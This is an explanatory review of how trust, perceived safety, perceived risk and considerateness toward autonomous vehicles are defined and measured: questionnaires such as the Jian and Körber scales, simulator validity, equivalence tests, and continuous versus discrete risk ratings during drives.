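# Trust and Perceived Safety in Autonomous Driving: What People's Ratings Capture and Where Top-Down Simulations Mislead

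## What trust, perceived safety and considerateness mean, and how they are studied

An autonomous vehicle (AV) steers, accelerates and brakes itself. Some AVs run without a driver. Others, including many ordinary cars with driver-assistance systems, need a person to watch the road and take over when the system cannot handle a situation. Engineers can count an AV's crashes and calculate how close it came to other road users, but neither figure measures how people felt inside the car or near it. People who feel unsafe may refuse to ride, or may switch the automation off when it would have helped. Researchers therefore ask people how they felt, which is still the standard way to assess perceived safety and trust, according to *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025).

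People rate autonomous driving under very different conditions, from sitting in a real car in real traffic to watching a simulated car on a laptop from directly overhead. After a lane-merging study with such a top-down view gave an unclear result, the research team suggested that the viewpoint had caused this. Testing whether viewpoint affects ratings requires some care in defining what people are rating.

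### One stop, several judgements

In a hypothetical example, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 54 km/h (15 metres per second) after a woman has stepped onto it. The car starts braking 22 metres from her and stops 2 metres away, as it has done thousands of times without failing. This takes a deceleration of about 5.6 m/s², enough to push everyone in the car into their seat belts. A second car on the same road, at the same speed, starts braking 47 metres from her and also stops 2 metres away, with a deceleration of 2.5 m/s².

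In engineering, safety means freedom from unacceptable risk, where risk combines how bad an event would be with how likely it is. By that standard the woman is equally safe in front of either car, though the driver behind the late braker may be at more risk. **Perceived safety** is how safe a person feels in or near a vehicle, whatever the actual chance of a crash, and she may well rate the two cars very differently. Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues (2026), in *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles*, write that people can perceive entirely safe behaviour as dangerous if it is unusual and the machine doesn't clearly signal what it is about to do.

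**Perceived risk** is how much danger a person senses at a given moment, usually rated as a number on a scale. For a passenger in the late-braking car, it might rise as the car nears the crossing, peak just before the brakes take hold, and drop once the car has stopped. The same passenger could still rate the whole trip as fairly safe. **Comfort** is how pleasant or unpleasant the ride is. A regular commuter who feels no danger may still dislike being thrown forward every morning.

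**Considerateness** is the judgement that a vehicle adjusted its driving for another road user's benefit. The woman may take the early braking as a courtesy. The car that braked late also gave way, but she had to wait to find out that it would. She is judging a motive, or something like one, and she could be wrong, because the other car may have braked early only for its own passengers' comfort.

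Researchers use these words inconsistently. *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction* (2021), a robotics survey, lists psychological safety, trust, comfort, stress, fear and anxiety as terms for related concepts. Sirgabsou and colleagues call perceived safety a synonym of psychological safety, but then argue that it leaves out much of what psychological safety involves. They classify perceived risk under trust. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, comfort includes both perceived safety and trust. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) treats trust, psychological safety, physical safety and spatial comfort (the room a vehicle leaves around a person) as separate concepts. Considerateness is harder to find. Sirgabsou and colleagues divide psychological safety into perceived control,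 predictability, trust and perceived support, none of which concerns whether the car did something for somebody else.

There is weak evidence that people's answers separate along these lines. In an exploratory analysis of partially automated driving, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated* (2026), "safe" scores tended to be lower when the vehicle's path had more jerk (more abrupt changes in acceleration). "Trust" scores were associated instead with how far the path deviated. Both scores rose with overtaking time. The paper cautions that these associations may be specific to the one scenario it studied.

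### Trust and reliance

**Trust** is a person's willingness to depend on the vehicle in a situation where it could fail them. The two definitions that dominate the literature differ on whether trust is an attitude or a willingness. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004) treats it as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), writing about trust between people, define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. *Trust Us* combines the two in a simple model in which a person weighs the attitude against perceived risk to form an intention to depend on the machine. For example, a commuter may have the same opinion of the car in January as in July, but take the wheel on ice because the perceived risk is higher.

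**Reliance** is what a person does with the automation, such as leaving it on, looking away or taking over. Lee and See describe a sequence in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to engage it, so a trust score does not by itself predict reliance. Trust questionnaires also differ in which of these stages they measure.

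A high trust score can be a problem, because people can trust a system too much. Lee and See speak of overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do and of distrust when it falls short. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that might have helped them. Kraus et al. (2019) apply this to cars in *The more you know*. They say trust needs to match what the automation can do because it underlies the choice between letting the automation drive and driving by hand.

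### Time to collision

To compare feelings with events, researchers need a measure of how close a situation came to a crash. According to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the most used measure is **time to collision**, which Hayward introduced in 1972. It is the gap to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car at 20 m/s that is 30 metres behind a car at 15 m/s has a time to collision of 30 / 5 = 6 seconds. Where paths cross, *Time to collision* (2025), an entry in the EU-funded glossary CCAM Taxonomy, divides the distance to the other party's line of movement by the vehicle's own speed. At the crossing, the late-braking car starts to brake at a time to collision of 22 / 15 = 1.5 seconds, and the early-braking car at 47 / 15 = 3.1 seconds.

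*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) defines time to collision more generally, as the shortest time until a chosen model of how the two parties will move puts them in the same place. It is infinite if the model predicts that they never meet.

The simple version of time to collision assumes constant speeds, so it leaves out the stop that the car is about to make. At 22 metres the value is 1.5 seconds whether the brakes are about to work or have failed. The woman on the crossing has much the same problem, because she cannot see what the car plans to do either. In other situations, the measure does not match how safe people feel. Two cars travelling at 30 m/s with 6 metres between them have an infinite time to collision because the gap is not closing, but few passengers would feel safe at that distance.

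### Who gives the rating, and from where

People rate AVs from several positions. A driver who supervises the automation can brake and is responsible for the vehicle. A passenger feels the same motion but cannot control it. Drivers of other cars have to guess whether the AV will yield, and they risk a collision if they guess wrong. Pedestrians have to make the same guess without a car to protect them. Remote viewers watch a recording or simulation and face no physical risk. Researchers often ask them to imagine being in one of the other positions, so their ratings describe an imagined experience.

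Camera position is a separate choice. A first-person view shows the scene as a driver, passenger or pedestrian would see it. A third-person view shows the vehicle from above and behind. A top-down, or bird's-eye, view shows the road from directly above. A researcher can show a top-down view and still ask how safe the passenger would feel.

The usual set-ups run from a picture on a screen to an ordinary road:

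| Set-up | What the rater sees | Vehicle motion the rater feels | Rater's influence on events | Physical danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | One frozen moment, from any viewpoint | None | None | None |
| Video | A fixed recording, from any viewpoint | None | None | None |
| Desktop simulation | A computer-generated scene on a monitor | None | Possible, by keyboard or small steering wheel | None |
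| Virtual reality | A headset scene that turns with the head | Usually none, though a pedestrian may be able to walk | Possible | None |
| Fixed-base simulator | A road on screens around a seat or car body | None | Steering and pedals, unless the car drives itself | None |
| Moving-base simulator | A road on screens around a cabin that moves | Partial | Steering and pedals, unless the car drives itself | None |
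| Test track | A real car on a closed road | Full | Varies | Small and controlled |
| Public road | Real traffic | Full | Varies | Real |

On tracks and roads, some researchers use Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden human drives a car that participants believe drives itself. This avoids the cost of a working AV, and the danger is as real as in any other car.

The setups within each row of the table vary widely. *The behavioral validity of dual-task driving performance in fixed and moving base* (Klüver, Herrigel and colleagues, 2015) compared a motorway drive with five simulators at the carmaker Daimler. The moving-base simulator was a dome 7.5 metres across on six actuators, riding on a 12.5-metre rail, with a complete car inside and a 360-degree picture. With the car placed across the rail, it still reproduced only 70% of sideways acceleration and 18% of acceleration and braking, so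 the occupant would feel the hard stop at the crossing as about 1 m/s². The simplest fixed-base simulator was a seat with a dashboard and three flat screens. The real-road drives were not quite ordinary either, since they took place only in dry daylight, with a professional instructor in the front passenger seat.

### Relative and absolute validity

A simulator can correctly show how conditions differ on the road without matching the values measured there. Researchers still use the distinction between **relative validity** and **absolute validity** from Blaauw (1982), *Driving Experience and Task Demands in Simulator and Instrumented Car*. Suppose people rate two braking styles 3.0 and 4.0 on the road, and other people rate the same styles 2.5 and 3.5 in a simulator. The simulator has relative validity because the order and the one-point difference are the same, but it lacks absolute validity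 because both ratings are half a point too low.

Suppose instead that the simulator ratings are 2.5 and 2.7. The better style still scores higher, but by much less. Klüver and colleagues point out that researchers disagree about whether this counts as relative validity. Blaauw required only the same order and direction, which the example meets. Later authors, including Klüver and colleagues, also require differences of equal size, which it does not have. Readers therefore need to know which version a paper means when it reports relative validity.

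Relative validity is enough for choosing between two braking styles. Absolute validity matters when the number itself will be used, for instance to check whether a ride meets a minimum comfort score or to estimate how many seconds drivers need to take over.

Blaauw compared a fixed-base simulator with an instrumented car on a straight road. Speed control showed good absolute and relative validity. Lateral control, or keeping position in the lane, showed good relative validity but not good absolute validity, which Blaauw attributed to drivers not feeling sideways movement in the simulator. Klüver and colleagues studied 310 people who drove by hand while operating a phone, radio or navigation system, and concluded that all five simulators had relative validity. The fixed-base simulators fell short on absolute values. Drivers wandered more in their lane there than on the motorway, and their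 distance to the car ahead varied about twice as much. Both studies measured how people drive, so neither shows that people's ratings of an AV transfer in the same way. Validity for one task in one simulator also does not automatically extend to other tasks or simulators.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

Claims of validity usually rest on a test that found no significant effect. Klüver and colleagues, for example, take relative validity to hold when the difference between tasks does not depend on the environment, and absolute validity when there is also no overall offset between environments. They tested about fifty people in each environment and also examined effect sizes. A researcher who tested fifteen people and ignored effect sizes could reach the same conclusion far more easily, because small studies often miss real differences.

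Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although a calculation had called for 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference the doctors cared about. The trial team concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but the data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

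An equivalence test checks whether a difference is too small to matter. The researcher first fixes the smallest difference that would matter and uses it to set an upper and a lower bound (Lakens, 2017, *Equivalence Tests*). The researcher then usually runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the true difference is above the upper bound and one of the hypothesis that it is below the lower bound. If the data reject both hypotheses, the researcher may conclude that any remaining difference is too small to matter. At the usual 5% level, this is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies wholly inside the bounds (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*).

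In an invented example, twenty people rate a drive from a first-person view and twenty others rate it from a top-down view, on a seven-point safety scale. The averages differ by 0.2, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2. The ordinary test gives a p-value of about 0.6, which is not significant. But the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −0.4 to 0.8, so if a difference of half a point matters, the study is too small to show whether the viewpoint makes one that large. With 200 people in each group and the same averages, the interval shrinks to roughly 0.0 to 0.4. The difference is still not significant at the 5% level, but the researcher can now also say that it is smaller than half a point.

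The answer depends on that half point. Tomek and colleagues give no universal rule for choosing it, but they ask researchers to state and justify their bounds. For a safety rating, that means saying how large a shift would change a decision about the car, preferably before anyone sees the data.

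## Questionnaires that measure trust and perceived safety

Each person in the invented viewpoint study answered a single question. Researchers can also use a questionnaire, in which people rate several statements (items) and the researcher averages the answers. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) cites a review that counted 30 scales for trust in technology but found that researchers most often wrote their own questions, many of them single items.

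Questionnaires on trust and perceived safety differ in the systems they cover. The Trust in Automated Systems scale (2000), also called the Jian scale after its first author, covers automated systems of any kind. Körber's Trust in Automation scale followed in 2019. The Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving (2020) covers only cars. The perceived-safety part of the Godspeed questionnaire comes from robotics, where Bartneck and colleagues published it in 2009.

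| Questionnaire | What it should measure | Items | Sample wording | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jian scale | Trust in an automated system | 12 | "The system is deceptive"; "I am confident in the system" | 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely) |
| Körber's scale | Trust in automation and the beliefs behind it | 19, in six subscales | "I can rely on the system"; "The developers are trustworthy" | 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) |
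| Situational Trust Scale | Trust in an automated car in one situation | 6 | "I trust the automation in this situation"; "The situation was risky" | 1 (fully disagree) to 7 (fully agree) |
| Godspeed, perceived safety | How safe a person feels around a robot | 3 | Word pairs: anxious–relaxed, agitated–calm, quiescent–surprised | Five points between the two words |

None of the four has an item on whether a vehicle was considerate, so researchers who study that write their own question.

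### Where the items came from

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) built the Jian scale from a list of words, as described in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English first sorted words by whether they related to trust. Then 120 people rated how closely each of the remaining 96 words related to trust or to distrust. Another 30 people rated the similarity of every pair among 30 of those words, 435 pairs in all. A cluster analysis, which groups things by similarity, sorted the 30 words into twelve groups, and the team wrote one statement for each. Deception, lie, falsity and cheat became "The system is deceptive". Some groups look odd, since love and friendship were in the group for "The system is reliable".

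Nobody in these studies rated a machine they had just used. The team called the scale "proposed" and said it still needed to be tested by making a system perform worse and checking whether people both relied on it less and rated it lower. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, an online collection of questionnaires for human-robot interaction, found no validity test in the original article and no explanation of how the team turned words into questionnaire statements.

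Körber started from theory instead. He wrote 57 items based on the accounts of trust by Mayer and colleagues and by Lee and See, then cut them to 19 after an online study. The six subscales cover the system's reliability and competence, how well people understand and can predict it, their familiarity with similar systems, the intentions of its developers, the person's general propensity to trust, and trust itself. Only two items belong to the trust subscale, and the others mostly measure reasons for trusting.

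Körber defines trust as an attitude of being willing to be vulnerable to what a system does, whether or not the person can monitor it or step in. The scale scores 62% on the expert checklist in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025). It lost one point because its final items do not capture that definition, and indeed none of them mentions vulnerability. It lost another because the first round had fewer than the 570 participants needed for ten per item.

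The six items of the Situational Trust Scale all refer to something the car has just done. Holthausen (2020), in *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)*, tested the scale in two studies. In the first, people watched videos and gave different scores to the one in which the automation nearly failed than to the others. In the second, people drove two routes in a simulator, one with only automated lane keeping and the other with adaptive cruise control as well. Both studies supported treating situational trust as distinct from general trust in automation.

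The Godspeed items are older than any of this work on cars, and they measure something different. Respondents rate their emotional state, and none of the items uses the word "safe." Bartneck and colleagues compiled the questionnaire from a literature review and reported reliability figures from earlier robot studies. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* still lists it first among questionnaires for psychological safety in encounters with AVs. That use needs some care, because a passenger can be surprised by a car that stops unusually gently, and the third word pair, which covers surprise, would count this against the car's safety.

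### How researchers check a scale

Internal consistency is usually the first check. If several items measure the same thing, people who give high answers to one should give high answers to the others. Cronbach's alpha expresses this as one number:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items. If answers to different items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is 0. If the answers rise and fall together, the variance of the total is much larger than that sum and alpha approaches 1. Researchers commonly call a value above 0.8 good.

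Suppose five passengers rate three Jian items after a ride:

| Passenger | "I am confident in the system" | "The system is reliable" | "I can trust the system" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| E | 6 | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 16.5 |

The item variances add up to 6, so alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 6/16.5), or about 0.95. Alpha would be the same if the numbers in the middle column were answers to "I felt safe during the ride". A high alpha means that the answers vary together, but they could reflect trust, perceived safety or a general liking for the car.

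Alpha also rises with the number of items, so a long questionnaire can reach a high value with loosely related items, while a short one needs items that are close to duplicates. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* reduced the Jian scale to the three items in the table above and found an alpha of 0.97. If the three items vary about equally, their average correlation must be roughly 0.92, which makes them close to duplicates.

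Factor analysis can help show whether a set of items measures one thing or several, which alpha does not. It looks for a small number of underlying factors that could have produced the correlations between the items. Suppose two trust items correlate at 0.8 with each other, two safety items do the same, and each trust item correlates with each safety item at only 0.3. A factor analysis would find two factors, but alpha for all four items would be about 0.78, which many researchers would accept as a sign of one good scale.

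Jian and colleagues designed their scale with trust and distrust as two ends of one line, so many researchers reverse the five negative items and average all twelve. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *To Trust or Distrust AI* with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched a video of an automated car and a video of a chatbot, with one system behaving well and the other badly. A one-factor model missed all the usual thresholds for a good fit. A model with separate trust and distrust factors met most of them, though its error of approximation was 0.103, above the team's limit of 0.06. The team recommends averaging items 6 to 12 for a trust score and items 1 to 5, without reversing them, for a distrust score.

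*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* also found two factors, in ratings of written scenarios about a self-driving car and other AI products. The team still considers the twelve items similar enough to measure trust, because alpha for the full scale was 0.94. That argument is weak because a scale with two factors can also have a high alpha, as the four-item example shows.

It is less clear what the two factors represent. Every distrust item in the Jian scale is negatively worded, so the distrust factor may partly reflect how people respond to negative statements. Both teams mention this possibility. Scharowski and colleagues think the distinction is real, partly because distrust was more strongly associated with negative emotions than trust was with their absence. A cleaner test would be to add negatively worded trust items, such as "I cannot rely on the system", and check which factor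 they load on.

Jian and colleagues' evidence for a single dimension was a correlation of −0.95 between trust and distrust, which they calculated across words. One group of people tended to place a word close to trust when another group placed it far from distrust. This is good evidence about how people understand the words, but it does not show that people who have just watched a car give opposite answers to "I am confident in the system" and "I am wary of the system". A driver who has to supervise a lane-keeping system could sensibly agree with both. "Wary" was the only item that loaded on both factors in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*.

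A scale should also respond when the thing it measures changes. The Jian scale does, at least when the change is large. Scharowski and colleagues used one video of an automated car driving through a city without trouble and another of an automated car that approached a crosswalk and seemed not to slow for a pedestrian. Average trust was 4.10 for the first and 2.06 for the second, and distrust was 2.90 and 4.95. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, a better-performing self-driving car scored 1.6 standard deviations higher. Trust scores also predicted whether people intended to use the system better than age, education or a general tendency to trust did. But participants gave both answers in one sitting and about an imagined product, so this doesn't show that the scale predicts reliance.

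### Whether trust and perceived safety are distinct

Researchers who develop and use these scales disagree about whether perceived safety is part of trust or separate from it. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* treats psychological safety as a separate concept that influences trust. *How Do Drivers Perceive Risks During Automated Driving Scenarios?* (Perello-March, Burns and colleagues, 2023) likewise treats perceived risk as something that affects trust, and measures the two with different questions. The Situational Trust Scale, however, includes one item saying that the situation was risky and another saying that the vehicle made an unsafe judgement, so a passenger who felt in danger gets a lower trust score by definition.

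Existing data do little to settle whether trust and perceived safety are separate things. The obvious test is to give the same people trust items and safety items and run a factor analysis on all of them. Scharowski and colleagues came close, but they asked only one question about risk, which they used to check that the videos worked as intended. The average risk rating, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 39 for the good car and 89 for the bad one. Trust fell as perceived risk rose, which would happen if trust and perceived safety were the same thing, but also if they were different things that a near miss affects at once.

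Separating trust from perceived safety takes cases where the two should differ. A passenger could trust the late-braking car at the crossing because of its record and still feel unsafe in it. A very timid car would feel safe, but nobody would trust it to get through a busy junction. The exploratory finding that "safe" and "trust" scores were associated with different features of the drive weakly supports this distinction.

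It seems reasonable to measure trust and perceived safety separately. If they turn out to be the same, measuring both only adds a minute for each participant. If they are different, a researcher who measured only one, or averaged them, cannot tell from the data which one a new braking style changed.

### The 2026 framework for psychological safety

Sirgabsou and colleagues propose a broader, four-part framework for engineers who want to find driving behaviour that could cause distress. They assign existing measures to each part.

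| Part | Questionnaires and ratings | Behaviour and body signals |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Jian scale, Körber's scale, Situational Trust Scale and others | Gaze, heart rate variability, use of the automation |
| Perceived risk (within trust) | Scales of situational and relational risk; five-point ratings | Gaze |
| Perceived control | Pearlin Mastery Scale, Locus of Control Scale; questionnaires on usability and workload | Gaze, heart rate, reaction tasks |
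| Predictability | Ratings of surprise and familiarity; anxiety scales | Gaze, heart rate, skin and muscle responses |
| Perceived support | Effect of explanations on trust | Time to take control, position in lane, how often people monitor the car |

Some of these assignments are doubtful. The Pearlin and Locus of Control scales measure how much control people feel they have over their lives in general, so a score is unlikely to change because a car braked late. The framework assigns no questionnaire to predictability, although Körber's scale, which it files under trust, has a predictability subscale. It also omits the Godspeed items and has no separate entry for perceived safety. Sirgabsou and colleagues put trust and perceived safety under one heading in their list of what an occupant could lose, but then list "loss of trust" and "loss of perceived safety" as separate losses.

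The framework has not yet been tested on data from passengers. The team applied it to one imagined case, in which an AV turns into a narrow street at dawn and makes an emergency stop for a pedestrian and a dog who have stepped partly into the road. They assigned the severities themselves, with surprise at the lowest level and shock at the highest. They suppose that questionnaire scores could supply these severities in future, but they give no rule for turning, say, a 3.2 on Körber's scale into a severity level. They also acknowledge that the four parts probably depend on each other. For now, the framework is most useful as a checklist of things that a trust score alone would not capture.

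### How wording and answer format change the result

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the original Jian scale skews towards positive ratings and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. Item order may be one cause. The printed form always puts its five negative statements, such as "The system is deceptive", before the items on confidence and reliability. People who have just disagreed that a car is deceptive may then rate it more favourably. Because everyone sees the items in the same order, any such effect would not average out across people. Shuffling the items for each person would fix that.

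Yes-saying, the habit of agreeing with whatever a questionnaire states, may also distort ratings. *Who's a yea-sayer?* (2022) explains that it makes a product look more popular than it is. If someone answers 5 to all twelve Jian items and the researcher reverses the five negative ones, those count as 3, and the overall score is (7 × 5 + 5 × 3) / 12, or 4.2, close to the midpoint of 4. With the two separate scores that Scharowski and colleagues recommend, the same person gets 5 for trust and 5 for distrust. The separate scores describe the answers better, but they lose the partial protection against yes-saying that reversing the negative items gives.

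A constant bias matters most when someone interprets a score on its own, such as by claiming that passengers' trust in a shuttle is "5 out of 7". It matters less when comparing two cars on the same questionnaire, as long as neither score is close to the top or bottom of the scale.

Researchers also change the wording, often by replacing "the system" with "the AI" or "the vehicle". Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications on trust in AI modify the questionnaires they use, usually without checking the altered version. According to *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers the Jian scale, such changes can easily undermine a validated questionnaire. Changing "system" to "vehicle" is probably harmless, but dropping half the items or replacing seven answer points with three is less likely to be.

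A three-point scale captures less detail than a seven-point scale. If the only choices are "unsafe", "neutral" and "safe", a passenger who would have given one car a 6 and another a 7 has to give both the same answer. If people's feelings follow a bell curve and the boundaries between answers fall in the best possible places, three answers preserve about 81% of the variation and seven preserve about 96%. A study with three-point answers then needs nearly a fifth more people to detect the same small difference. Real boundaries are seldom so well placed. If almost everyone feels fairly safe, nearly all the answers will be "safe", and adding more people helps little.

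Scores on a longer scale can also be close to the maximum. Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues (2025), in *TRUCE-AV*, gave Körber's scale to 31 people who rode in a simulated AV. The items on the developers' intentions averaged 4.30 out of 5 before the drives and 4.55 afterwards. A much better car could have raised that average by at most another 0.45, so a small improvement there may reflect the limit of the scale as much as people's opinions.

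**One item or several.** A single question is quick and sometimes the only practical option. Perello-March and colleagues knew of no validated self-report tool for perceived risk in driving, so they wrote two questions of their own, answered from 1 to 7, to measure how risky an automated drive felt. Scharowski and colleagues advise against single items but used one for risk, for much the same reason. Single items give noisier ratings. In Scharowski and colleagues' data, the seven trust items had an alpha of 0.94, which implies a correlation of about 0.69 between any two of them. With only one of the seven, they would have needed about a third more people to find the same difference between two cars. Alpha also can't be calculated for a single item, so readers can't tell how noisy it was.

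The people who watched the automated-car videos filled in both the Jian scale and the Situational Trust Scale. The good and bad cars differed by 3.06 points (about 2.8 standard deviations) on the situational scale and by 2.04 points (about 1.6) on the Jian trust items. This is expected, because one bad crossing should hardly change the answer to "I am familiar with the system". The comparison is somewhat biased towards the situational scale, because two of its six items concern risk and unsafe judgement, which the bad video showed, and that video came from the work that introduced the scale. Even so, a situational scale is probably the better choice for comparing two braking styles, while a general one suits the question of whether somebody would depend on this kind of car at all.

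### Asking before or after the ride

Many researchers give a questionnaire before and after a drive and take the difference as the effect of the drive. This works only for items that make sense beforehand. Bhalla and colleagues could use only three of the six subscales in Körber's trust questionnaire before the ride. They gave the other three, including trust in the system itself, only afterwards, so we can't tell whether the drives changed those ratings.

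Of the three that they repeated, only familiarity changed significantly. It fell from 2.46 to 2.14, meaning that people reported less experience with similar systems after spending more than twenty minutes in an automated car. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that participants understood "similar" differently the second time. Perhaps cruise control had seemed similar until they sat in a car that did all the driving. Psychologists call this a response shift. It can also affect trust items, so a 4 before the first ride may not mean the same as a 4 after it.

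Scores on the developer-intention items rose by a quarter of a point (p = 0.19). Bhalla and colleagues interpret this as stable trust in the developers, but a non-significant result from 27 people is not enough to show that trust stayed the same.

Trust scores also depend on when the second questionnaire is given. In the experiment by Kraus et al., trust dropped after the car malfunctioned or handed control back to the driver, and it recovered as the car drove on without errors. A researcher who asks straight after the fault will therefore report lower trust in the same car than one who waits until the end of the drive. Clear information before the drive prevented the drop, so what the experimenter says at the start can also change the score.

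Participants in Perello-March and colleagues' study experienced two minutes of suburban traffic and two minutes of a busy city centre before a truck came from a side road and forced the car into a garden fence. They rated the risk of "the whole scenario" only after the crash. The team had good reason to wait, since stopping the simulation just before the crash could have made it less realistic. But the ratings combine participants' impressions of the calm minutes with their memory of the truck. A researcher who wants to know how the city centre felt on its own has to collect ratings during the drive.

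## Ratings taken during the drive, compared with behaviour and body signals

The simplest way to collect ratings during a drive is to ask the same short question several times. In the simulator study by Bhalla and colleagues, people gave a trust score from 1 to 10 in response to a pop-up on a console. The pop-up appeared after each event, such as a pedestrian crossing or an ambulance overtaking, and after some uneventful stretches. The car kept driving while people answered. They gave ten scores in the first drive and seven in the second, roughly one every minute or two. This is enough to compare trust after the pedestrian crossing with trust after the ambulance overtaking, but too infrequent to show when trust began to fall or how quickly it recovered.

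### Recording a feeling as it changes

To collect ratings during the drive, researchers give people a device they can operate by hand. Bhalla and colleagues' participants pressed a handheld lever harder the more uncomfortable they felt, and a computer recorded its position 300 times a second on a scale from 0 to 100. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, 32 people in a moving-base simulator turned a knob between 0 (extremely uncomfortable) and 10 (extremely comfortable), with 5 as neutral. Other researchers have used sliders, or a sensor that measures how hard someone squeezes.

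These devices can't distinguish a steady feeling from a lapse of attention. A lever that nobody is pressing reads near zero, whether the passenger is relaxed or has forgotten about it. A knob stays where the passenger last left it.

Huang, Yang and Hu (2025), in *Predicting Driver's Perceived Risk*, avoided gaps in the ratings by playing a video only while the viewer held down a key, from 1 for no risk to 5 for high risk. Their 20 participants, all licensed drivers, watched 113 clips of real driving, 74 minutes in total, on three screens that showed the road ahead, both front sides and the mirrors. Viewers can still keep holding the same key without paying attention, and the method can't work in a moving car because the drive can't be paused whenever a passenger stops rating.

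Ratings taken during the drive contain fewer independent observations than the number of data points suggests. In *Research on a Driver's Perceived Risk Prediction Model Considering Traffic Scene Interaction*, Yang, Huang and Hu (2025) had 42 people rate about 24 minutes of video of real driving with keys from 0 to 4, and reported about 14,600 data points. That is ten readings per second, and each is nearly always the same as the one before it.

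### Continuous or discrete answers

People using a continuous method have to watch the road, notice how they feel and operate a device at the same time, which may be why the method does not always give better data. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* cites a simulator experiment on comfort that compared continuous pressing with separate answers on a smartphone. With the smartphone, people gave more similar answers to the same ride, and their answers were less biased.

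A separate study of perceived risk supports the result of the comfort experiment, which is not conclusive on its own. *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (He, Happee and Wang, 2023) used data from a simulator in which people supervised an automated car while other cars merged in front of it and braked hard. Participants squeezed a pressure sensor on the steering wheel throughout and gave a spoken rating from 0 to 10 after each event. The team found that people squeezed in a fixed pattern regardless of the risk at that moment, probably because of how they understood the instructions. It concluded that the pressure traces held no reliable information about timing and did not report a check against them.

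The spoken ratings also matched better when the team compared the size of the responses with four mathematical models of perceived risk. All four models came closer to the 414 spoken ratings than to the highest point of each squeeze, with typical errors of 2.2 to 2.8 points out of 10 against 3.4 to 3.7. One would expect this if the squeeze peaks are noisier.

The knob did somewhat better. Each person experienced every ride twice, and the two traces were mostly similar, though the team removed inconsistent traces before averaging. People turned the knob at different moments, so averaging flattened the dips in the curve. To compare rides, the team instead used the lowest point of each person's trace.

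### Inferring a curve from separate answers

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, tried to combine the advantages of both methods. They collected simple answers from a very large number of people and calculated how perceived risk probably changed between those answers.

The team simulated 105 motorway events of four types: the car ahead braked hard, a car merged from a slip road and then braked, a car changed lanes towards the automated car, or the automated car itself merged into dense traffic. They cut each event into five or six clips of six seconds. Participants recruited online judged the events as users of the automated car, rating the most dangerous moment of each clip on a slider from 0 to 10. The study did not vary the camera position, and the team lists viewpoint among the factors that might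 change both the level of the ratings and the cues people rely on.

Each person rated 16 events, or 84 clips. If all 2,164 people had rated every clip, there would have been nearly 182,000 ratings. After quality checks 141,628 remained, so the checks removed about a fifth. Most of that loss probably comes from a rule that dropped a person's ratings for an event if they correlated with the group's average pattern at less than 0.3. This removes random clicking, but it also removes the ratings of anyone who found a different moment frightening.

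The calculation treats perceived risk during an event as a baseline plus a series of bumps:

r(t) = b(t) + F(w₁k₁(t − τ₁), w₂k₂(t − τ₂), …)

Here r(t) is perceived risk at time t and b(t) is the baseline. Each k is a bump that rises quickly and falls slowly, τ is its start time, and w is its height. F combines the bumps, either by adding them or by taking something close to the highest. The start times come from the script of the event, such as when the other car begins to change lanes or brake. The shapes come from the squeeze traces of 25 people in the earlier simulator experiment. The ratings therefore mainly determine the heights and the baseline.

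Suppose a participant rates three successive clips 2, 6 and 3, and the car ahead brakes early in the second clip. The method starts a bump in the curve at that moment and raises it until the curve peaks near 6 in that clip. The curve is probably highest in the third clip at its start, so the 3 helps determine how fast the curve falls.

The team tested the method on nine simulator events that they had not used to set the shapes. They reduced each 18-second squeeze trace to three numbers, the maximum in each six-second window, fixed the start and end values, and rebuilt the curve. The rebuilt curve differed from the original by an average of 0.29 points on the 0–10 scale, and the rank correlation between them was 0.72. The 95% uncertainty band contained the original 92.1% of the time.

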